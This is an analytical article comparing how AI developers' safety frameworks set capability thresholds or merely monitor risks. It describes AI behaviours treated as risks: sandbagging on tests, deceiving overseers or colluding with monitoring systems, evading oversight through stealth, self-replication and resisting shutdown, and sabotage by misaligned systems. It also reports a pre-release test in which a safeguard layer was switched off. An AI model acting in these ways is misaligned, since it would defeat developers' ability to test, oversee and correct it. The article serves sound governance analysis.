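# Monitored risk categories without thresholds in AI safety frameworks

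## How safety frameworks use capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it will look for in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all centre on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which the developer has to change how it handles a model.

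These frameworks ordinarily set a capability threshold for a risk and require the developer to respond when a model reaches it. Some also name risks that the developer commits to monitor without setting a threshold for action.

### From a named risk to a safeguard

A developer starts by choosing risk domains, which are named areas of possible severe harm. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Some companies add autonomous replication (a model copying itself across servers and earning the money to keep running), large-scale persuasion, or models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

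A developer cannot test a model for "biological weapons" in general, so it writes a threat model, which describes a path from a model's capability to a specific harm. Meta, for example, describes small groups of low or moderate skill who become able to carry out complex laboratory protocols and can then make known weapons of medium impact. With this much detail, the developer can identify which steps currently stop people and what a model would have to do to get them past those steps. Google DeepMind defines its main thresholds this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for the path to end in severe harm.

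An evaluation tests whether a model has such a capability. It may be a set of automatically graded questions, a task the model attempts with software tools, or a trial in which people do a task with the model's help. Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with trials of how much it helped novices, a test of whether it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions.

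If the evidence indicates that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, which make the harm less likely even though the model has the capability. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, or restrict who gets access. It can also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the other safeguards. The developer reports the results of its safety tests in a system card, a document published with the model. Most frontier developers now publish such a document, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), though some call it a model card or a model report.

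A developer could instead state its limit as an amount of risk, for instance that its model must not raise the chance of a given economic loss from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk is closer to what people care about, but it is much harder to estimate because it also depends on how many criminals there are and what other tools they have, so developers mostly rely on capability. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's count contain capability thresholds, and those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, and a threshold adds a rule for when stronger safeguards are required.

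### The High level for biological and chemical capability

OpenAI's 2025 framework has thresholds in three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research). Each domain has two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical capability introduces a new kind of danger.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021, so the help that people already get from more recent AI models does not raise the baseline. "Known" excludes new pathogens, since helping an expert develop a highly dangerous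 one counts as Critical. The threshold is based on the risk that terrorists and other non-state groups will attack more often, using agents that already exist.

To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI tests its knowledge of five stages of making and using a biological weapon, which it labels ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It also tests whether the model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what someone might later get out of the model. Automated tests come first. If they leave doubt, slower work can follow, such as expert consultation or laboratory studies.

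The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders whom the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees and can review these decisions, and the board itself can reverse them.

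Once OpenAI rates a model's capability as High, it must protect the model with security controls of a defined standard, including strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Before releasing the model to the public, it must also have safeguards against misuse. The company prepares a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the harm could occur in that release, the safeguard against each, and evidence of how well each safeguard works. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be.

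In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can operate a computer terminal and draw on outside data sources, as High in biology and chemistry and activated the required safeguards. It did the same for the main reasoning model in GPT-5, for the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026 and for the two GPT-6.2 models that November. Outside groups sometimes check the safeguards before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. One layer of protection had been switched off for the test. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a variant that refused all the requests. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in a backup layer.

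### If-then commitments

The biological rule has the basic form "if a model can do X, we will do Y first". People in AI policy came to call such promises if-then commitments. Their appeal is that nobody has to agree on when a model will be able to do X, or whether one ever will. A developer that expects dangerous models next year can make the same commitment as one that expects them in twenty years, and neither has to adopt heavy safeguards before it needs them.

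Safety frameworks based on capability thresholds go back to METR's 2023 proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies, which companies began to adopt that September. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document about legal requirements, still cites METR's proposal as a source of the company's approach.

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By METR's count, four more have joined since. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The signatories also agreed to explain how they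 chose these thresholds, monitor how close their models came to them, and give examples of intolerable situations. They committed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

Under the commitments, companies may define a threshold by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as they can assess whether a model has breached it. The commitments are voluntary and don't list the risks that need thresholds. A company that sets thresholds for three domains but not a fourth can therefore say it has complied, provided it doesn't regard the fourth as a severe risk as the commitments use the term.

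A binding trigger is a capability threshold paired with a response that the developer has committed to make. It is binding only in a limited sense, because a company can rewrite its own framework. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

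Thresholds also leave room for interpretation, as OpenAI's first encounter with a Critical level showed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that the 2025 framework contains no safeguards for Critical models. The framework instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model then in development. It tightened security and paused the Astra work that did not meet the new requirements, while the rest continued. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned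 run. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after confirming that it was Critical. Neither August announcement said that the new controls were the missing Critical standard, so it is debatable whether OpenAI carried out the halt it had promised or a milder version of it. The threshold still had a clear effect, since OpenAI stopped some research at a cost it called great.

### The threshold and the score

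The High biological threshold describes what a person could do with a model's help. No evaluation measures this directly, since that would mean having novices make weapons, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model released in October 2026, lists tests on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments and virology, among others. For each automated test, the company sets a score in advance, which it calls an "indicative threshold". A model that reaches this score may have reached the High threshold. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also uses what it calls holistic judgment, including how far it trusts the test.

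A model can trigger precautions or alerts before it is shown to have a dangerous capability. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it took precautions with the model despite having no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google deliberately sets some alerts to go off before a model reaches the capability level itself. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed one such "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattack in 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Test scores can also overstate the danger, because a model may do well on written questions that turn out to have little to do with success at a laboratory bench.

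Companies differ in how much they rely on quantitative benchmarks and on thresholds described in words. METR observes that xAI and Magic rely on benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers thresholds in words because they leave it flexibility while the science is still developing. Magic, which develops coding models, also began with written descriptions of the capability levels that would call for strong mitigations, and promised to develop detailed evaluations before it deployed frontier models. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is easy to write but hard to test. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. In November 2026, OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High and the related GPT-6.2 Sol as below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI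 Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

A developer can write a threshold before it has a good test for it. Such a threshold has limited force, because without an indicator people will disagree about whether a model has crossed it, and the company that wrote it will usually decide. But it still records what the company would consider too dangerous to release without further protection. A developer that says it cannot yet measure a capability has explained why it lacks an indicator, but not necessarily why it lacks a threshold.

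Developers can also test for a capability without setting a threshold for it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a new test, which the company calls exploratory, of whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI suggests that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate, and it considers the test a "useful proxy" for that capability.

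OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies what a novice must not be able to do with a pathogen. It also lists nuclear and radiological weapons, and models that replicate themselves and resist shutdown, under Research Categories, its name for capability areas that OpenAI studies but has not given thresholds. Anthropic kept a list of capabilities under investigation from 2024 to 2026, and Google DeepMind has had exploratory entries. All three developers considered these risks serious enough to name in their frameworks but did not set thresholds for them.

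## What counts as a monitored category without a threshold

A monitored category is a risk domain that a developer names in its safety framework and undertakes to follow without setting a binding trigger for it. No developer uses the term, and the labels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use instead do not line up with one another. Five yes-or-no questions sort the entries better than the labels do:

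1. Does the developer name the domain in its framework?
2. Does the developer state a level of capability at which the risk becomes serious?
3. Must the developer test its models for that capability?
4. Must the developer respond in some way when a model reaches the level?
5. Must the developer decide by a set date whether to adopt a threshold?

A binding trigger consists of a stated level and a required response. Testing requirements show how closely the developer must monitor a risk, and a deadline would require that monitoring to end in a decision. A risk that the developer handles outside its framework doesn't qualify as a monitored category. OpenAI studies persuasion and restricts political campaigning with its tools, but *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places persuasion outside the framework, so it is not a monitored category.

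A description of a dangerous capability becomes a threshold only when the developer ties an obligation to it, however precise the description is. OpenAI defines its nuclear and radiological Research Category partly as the ability to "meaningfully counterfactually enable" someone to create a radiological threat. This is about as precise as its High threshold for biology, which uses nearly the same words. But OpenAI does not treat the nuclear definition as a threshold, and it lists only a "potential response" of heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI could therefore release a model that met the definition without clearly breaking its framework.

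Whether a risk has a threshold matters most when a company decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026), treats a model that reaches none of its listed capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Under this rule, a risk without a capability level cannot delay a release, however closely Google monitors it.

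### "Tracked" usually means that a threshold exists

In the main frameworks, "tracked risk" means roughly a risk with thresholds, though a new reader would probably take it to mean one that a company is only watching. OpenAI's three Tracked Categories, for example, are the domains that have thresholds. The 2023 beta version of its framework already rated Tracked Risk Categories by level of risk, before and after mitigation. The word "monitor" is no clearer, because OpenAI uses it for both Tracked Categories and Research Categories.

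Microsoft uses "tracked capability" much as OpenAI uses "Tracked Category". METR quotes Microsoft's framework, under which the company grades each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical and uses the grade in decisions about safeguards and deployment. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model is graded low if it gives no answer or only repeats public information, so Microsoft can track a capability that its models barely have. A model is graded medium if it gives an expert with doctoral training some help in developing a known threat. It is graded high if it gives such an expert a meaningful advantage in making a novel threat, or gives a moderately skilled person the same advantage with a known one. It is graded critical if, among other things, it makes a known threat significantly easier for someone with little skill.

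G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, lists two hazardous capabilities that it "will monitor for": biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Each entry refers to a point at which the capability would call for "strict, proactive measures". METR counts both entries as capability thresholds.

The labels make it hard for outsiders to compare companies. METR's list of the threat models in each framework includes cyber operations for Anthropic, alongside two domains that had thresholds. But cyber operations was never a formal category in Anthropic's earlier policy, only a capability under active assessment, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. For OpenAI, METR lists the three Tracked Categories but none of the five Research Categories. A count based on that list would include Anthropic's monitored risk and miss all of OpenAI's.

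### Google's Tracked Capability Levels

Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in April 2026. These are thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the main thresholds tied to severe harm. Without added safeguards, a model at a TCL could pose a heightened risk of harm that is "significant but not severe".

The first TCL concerns CBRN weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm. The corresponding CCL covers the same actors and the same kind of scenarios, but Google expects the additional harm to be "at severe scale".

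The other TCL, for stealth and situational awareness, covers models that might act against the people overseeing them. Situational awareness here means a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth means its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". No CCL corresponds directly to this level. The two CCLs in the same domain are about AI research. One is for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other is for a model that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

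Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations to check how close a model is to either kind of level. Only CCLs have alert thresholds, which should go off if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. A GovAI staff member notes in the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that TCLs also differ from alert thresholds. A TCL describes a smaller danger in its own right, while an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a severe one.

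Google also requires less documentation for a TCL than for a CCL. When a model reaches either, Google assesses the risk that would remain with its safeguards in place. For a CCL, it must also write a safety case, which explains why the severe risks are now acceptable in a form reviewers can assess. Google also recommends a security level for each CCL, based on a scale from the research institute RAND in which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. It recommends level 2+ for the misuse CCLs, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for automated AI research, but no level for either TCL. For stealth and situational awareness, Google only has to judge that its security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models.

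Google still can't make a model at a TCL generally available until an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the stealth TCL, this requirement also covers high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. Google must periodically reassess a model at that level and, if the risk from internal use is unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can accept the risk without new safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

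*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the TCLs as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but criticises both definitions. The CBRN TCL differs from its CCL only in the words "significant" and "severe", and Google does not explain how to tell them apart. The stealth TCL is arguably the most important to get right, but its definition is vague and it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. These criticisms are fair. OpenAI at least puts numbers on severe harm, while Google gives none, which leaves its staff wide discretion over which level a model has reached. The trigger is therefore easy to dispute, but Google does have to act once it decides that a model has reached a TCL.

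### Thresholds with a part missing

OpenAI's Critical levels, which stated a capability in 2025 but no safeguards, are a hard case for the five questions. The company expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. But on August 18, 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached one, it still wrote that it "will evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra had reached a Critical level and described the safeguards for such a model. These had to stop malicious users from finding and exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems, and to detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself, including inside the company. By then OpenAI had already restarted a large training run that it had held back until new safety requirements were in place. In late September, with Astra on the market, OpenAI's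 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that a framework for codifying the company's new training practices was still in progress.

OpenAI was late to write safeguards for the Critical level, but the level was never a monitored category, because OpenAI had promised to halt development until the safeguards were written. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) accordingly reported the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. By contrast, OpenAI can continue development even if it never finishes its research on nuclear risk. To classify an incomplete entry, it helps to ask what the developer must do until the entry is complete.

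For some Research Categories, OpenAI lists a response without defining the level of capability that would trigger it. Its potential response to models that can replicate themselves and resist shutdown is to convert that domain to a Tracked Category. OpenAI does not state how much of the capability would call for this, and someone would still have to write the thresholds after the conversion. The response for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, depends on ratings in other domains. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, the listed response is to require a safeguards report about misalignment. A biological or cyber rating can therefore trigger the report, but long-range autonomy alone cannot, whatever its level.

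Harmful manipulation at Google is the reverse of these cases, because it has a complete threshold with a tentative label. A model reaches this CCL if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale. Google marks the level "exploratory", calls research in the area nascent and warns that it may change the entry substantially. The label reflects Google's confidence in the threshold. But Google also recommends a security level, and its rules on safety cases and review before release make no exception for exploratory levels. As the framework stands, a model that reached this level would therefore go through the same process as one that reached the cyber CCL.

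Google's misalignment entry was also exploratory until the company merged it with AI research in version 3.1. Since then, each of the framework's four domains has had at least one capability level. The closest remaining case is Google's statement that it monitors for future risks from insiders who misuse its models. It has set no special level for these risks because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. Insiders are a type of attacker and not a risk domain, so this case at most loosely resembles a monitored category.

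In its 2024 policy, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards and introduced a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities instead. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model that reached the checkpoint would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to meet a higher safety standard. The checkpoint is harder to classify because it had both a defined level and a response. However, Anthropic could have released a model that reached it with the same protections as before. Monitoring consists of further study, so the checkpoint belongs with the monitored categories.

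### The third version of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Versions before 3.0 paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require. The company described them as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if necessary.

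The new policy centres on a three-column table. The left column lists capability thresholds, and the middle one summarises what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The right column gives its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. Anthropic's plan for a given threshold may therefore be much weaker than its recommendation. Anthropic has taken on only the plans in the middle column and a set of promises that depend on what its rivals do.

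Anthropic's own commitments on chemical and biological weapons are fairly firm. If a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. The next threshold is a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19. At that point, Anthropic will cover a wider range of uses with protections that are at least as strong. It recommends stronger protections to the industry, which would probably mean RAND's security level 4, described by Williams and Freund as protection against theft by state-level attackers.

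The row on misaligned AI systems is weaker because reaching its stated threshold does not oblige Anthropic to handle a model any differently. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as enough autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. It commits to describing the systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months anyway.

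The last row, on automated research, has a threshold, though Anthropic took several attempts to define it and admits that it has been hard to put into practice. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the rate of AI progress had doubled or was about to, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that pointed to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic added in July that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

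The response to automated research is partly a list of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of internal AI development. Many of these come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company says sets public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic also promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has a model capable of such research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. It doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably the most dangerous of these situations, although it says it would strongly consider pausing.

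This row also lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where automated research could be dangerous. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it is easier to assess and probably suits current systems best. The other fields also have a level, but nobody is required to check whether a model has reached it.

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the implied pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they note that the old commitments were always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this to any case where another developer was passing one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic switched from starting with strong safeguards,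 which it could lower if rivals did not match them, to starting with weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

They accept Anthropic's argument that a company that pauses alone may let less careful developers set the pace. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the consequences for the company could be severe. On balance they prefer honesty about these limits to "commitments that won’t be followed in practice", though they object that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. This defence of the change is reasonable, but the change also means that readers can now infer less from a threshold in the policy about what Anthropic will do.

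### Where the line falls

Some commitments are more binding than others. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is one of the stricter ones. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its rivals, and for sabotage, Anthropic promises only a report.

A workable definition is that a category has a threshold if the developer must handle a model differently once it reaches a stated level, at least under conditions the developer has written down. Different handling includes adding or maintaining safeguards and holding back a release until someone approves it, but not more testing or another report. By this definition, a monitored category without a threshold can still have a stated level, as the autonomy checkpoint did, but most have none.

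| Entry | Named? | Level stated? | Testing required? | Response required at the level? | Deadline to decide on a threshold? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, safeguards | Not needed | Binding trigger |
| OpenAI: Critical levels (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, halt until safeguards exist | Not needed | Binding trigger |
| Google: CCLs, including harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, safety case and review | Not needed | Binding trigger |
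| Google: TCLs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, lighter review | Not needed | Binding trigger |
| Microsoft: tracked capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, safeguards according to grade | Not needed | Binding trigger |
| Anthropic 3.4: chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, ASL-3 protections or better | Not needed | Binding trigger |
| Anthropic 3.4: automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, delay depends on rivals | Not needed | Conditional trigger |
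| Anthropic 3.4: misaligned systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reporting only | No | Monitored category |
| Anthropic 2024: autonomy checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes | More testing and preparation only | No | Monitored category |
| Anthropic before 3.0: cyber operations | Yes | No | "Active assessment" | No | No | Monitored category |
| OpenAI: Research Categories | Yes | Not as a threshold | No fixed test | Potential responses only | No | Monitored category |
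| OpenAI: persuasion (since 2025) | No | No | No | No | No | Outside the framework |

None of the monitored categories has a deadline for deciding whether to set a threshold. Google comes closest to a general deadline, since it reviews its framework at least once a year and may then change or keep its risk domains and levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever the company moved to a new set of safeguards. OpenAI promises only periodic reviews of its Research Categories. A domain can therefore remain a monitored category indefinitely without the developer breaking any promise.

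## Reasons developers give for setting no threshold

Developers who set no threshold usually say that nobody can measure the risk yet, that the capability does no direct harm, that the relevant knowledge is secret, that defenders may gain as much as attackers, or that the science is too young. Some of these are good reasons to call a threshold provisional or to choose its safeguards later, but they are weaker reasons to have no threshold, mainly because another company, or the same company in another document, has usually set one for a similar risk.

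### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the most systematic account. It makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds, if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
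3. Severe: a plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with so little skill, using the tools available before frontier AI (in 2021, for example).
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI says the Research Categories do not meet these criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It does not say which criterion each category fails, though its definitions and comments give strong hints.

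| Research Category | Criterion it appears to fail | Basis for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Measurable, perhaps also plausible | OpenAI calls the threat models not yet "sufficiently mature" |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Measurable, perhaps also plausible | The same comment covers both categories |
| Sandbagging | Severe | The harm would come through another domain |
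| Undermining safeguards | Severe | The harm would come through another domain |
| Nuclear and radiological | Measurable | Full study requires classified information |

Measurability is the most important criterion for setting a threshold. A risk has to meet every criterion, so extreme severity cannot make up for poor tests. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, yet it has a threshold for neither. This is odd, because one would normally want a developer to be more careful about the worse harm, even if it was harder to study.

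The plausibility criterion also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, favours treating these unknown unknowns as a category of threat. A developer could hardly write a capability threshold for that category, but it could still promise a response, such as pausing when a model does something its staff cannot explain.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

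OpenAI writes that some Research Categories need more work "before they can be rigorously measured". This is a reason to wait, because a promise to act at some level means little if no test can show that a model has reached it. Lacking a threat model is a bigger obstacle than lacking a test, which only weakens a threshold. Without a threat model, the developer doesn't yet know which capability the threshold should describe.

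OpenAI says the threat models for autonomous replication are immature, but its definition is fairly detailed. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It must also do this without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories, so a model that spread by breaking into servers might count as a cybersecurity risk instead. OpenAI's own definition therefore adds to the difficulty, because evaluators would have to look for a model that causes severe harm without advanced hacking.

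OpenAI has also accepted other thresholds that are hard to test. In its 2023 beta framework, it committed to rating models by level of risk while it was still building the evaluations. The 2025 Critical level for AI self-improvement can be indicated either by a research agent better than human scientists or by a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI could confirm the second indicator only after months of the acceleration it wants to guard against.

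OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes levels for capabilities that the company leaves without thresholds elsewhere, including three tiers for loss of control. A second-tier model roughly matches an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. An example of the third tier is a model that can acquire resources despite active countermeasures. These tiers cover much of the same ground as the Research Categories for autonomy, replication and sandbagging. OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, but it reviews them when deciding whether to accept a model's remaining risk. It wrote this document to meet legal requirements, so the difficulty of measurement did not stop it from describing levels when it had another reason to.

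### Young science and manipulation

Three companies started from nearly the same premise about manipulation and reached different conclusions, which makes it a good test of both the measurement argument and the argument that the science is too young. Google calls research into manipulation as a severe risk "nascent", but still set a critical capability level (CCL) for it. OpenAI gives the same reason for taking an exploratory approach without tiers. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, as "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

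Google was still working on its tests when it introduced the critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation in September 2025. A Google DeepMind representative said that the company continued to track the capability and had developed new evaluations with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Inadequate tests therefore do not by themselves prevent a developer from describing a threshold in words.

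OpenAI gives a better reason than that the field is young. It thinks many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring a model after release rather than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, since the harm probably depends as much on how many people use a model for propaganda as on how persuasive it is in laboratory tests. But OpenAI could still set a threshold for monitoring, by promising to restrict a model once the company detected manipulation campaigns of a certain size.

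Google has also made a threshold binding with little visible change in the science. In September 2025, it published almost the same definition it now uses for the stealth TCL, but called it "illustrative only" and attached no rule for accepting the risk. It added such a rule seven months later. Google may have learned things in the meantime that don't appear in the definition, but it evidently considered the old wording good enough to act on.

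### Thresholds that create false confidence

An untestable threshold may be worse than none, because a developer can report that a model has not reached the threshold when it knows only that it found no sign that the model had. Readers may take the report as evidence of safety. A developer that openly admits it cannot measure a risk at least doesn't mislead readers in this way.

A vague threshold, such as the stealth TCL that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises, can also make decisions arbitrary. Two reviewers may disagree about whether the same results show that a model can "substantially" change people's beliefs, and the company that settles the dispute has a commercial interest in launching its product.

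These are good objections to careless thresholds, but removing the threshold solves neither problem. If Google deleted the manipulation CCL, it would avoid an arbitrary decision only because its rules would no longer require one, and a highly manipulative model could pass without anyone having to argue that it was below a threshold.

Developers can keep a bad test from giving false reassurance by deciding in advance to add safeguards when results are inconclusive. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as having crossed its thresholds unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below them. OpenAI likewise reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

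If a test is too poor to clear any model, the rule requires the developer to protect harmless models as if they were dangerous. Anthropic partly solved this by checking for an easier capability that a model would presumably need before it could reach the dangerous level. If a model could not independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, Anthropic considered that enough to show it had not reached either of the company's thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic also regarded this checkpoint as a step towards other capabilities, such as autonomous replication. This method works only until models pass the checkpoint, but it lets a developer set a threshold before it has a direct test.

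Poor measurement justifies labeling a threshold provisional and defaulting to caution, but it justifies setting no threshold only if the developer cannot yet describe the capability it is worried about.

### Capabilities that weaken other safeguards

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on tests. It belongs to a group of capabilities that, as OpenAI puts it, "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against other risks.

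This distinction is reasonable because hiding an ability doesn't itself hurt anyone, and how much it matters depends on the ability. A model that conceals its knowledge of pathogens, unlike one that conceals its skill at chess, may make OpenAI's biological tests useless. OpenAI therefore lists potential responses that work through its other assessments. It could find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. For models that undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or colluding with the AI systems that monitor them, it could require protections that hold up against this behaviour.

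OpenAI lists the requirement for stronger protections only for models already rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category. A model that sandbagged well might score below High and so avoid the requirement. OpenAI's response to sandbagging should close this gap, but only if OpenAI notices the sandbagging.

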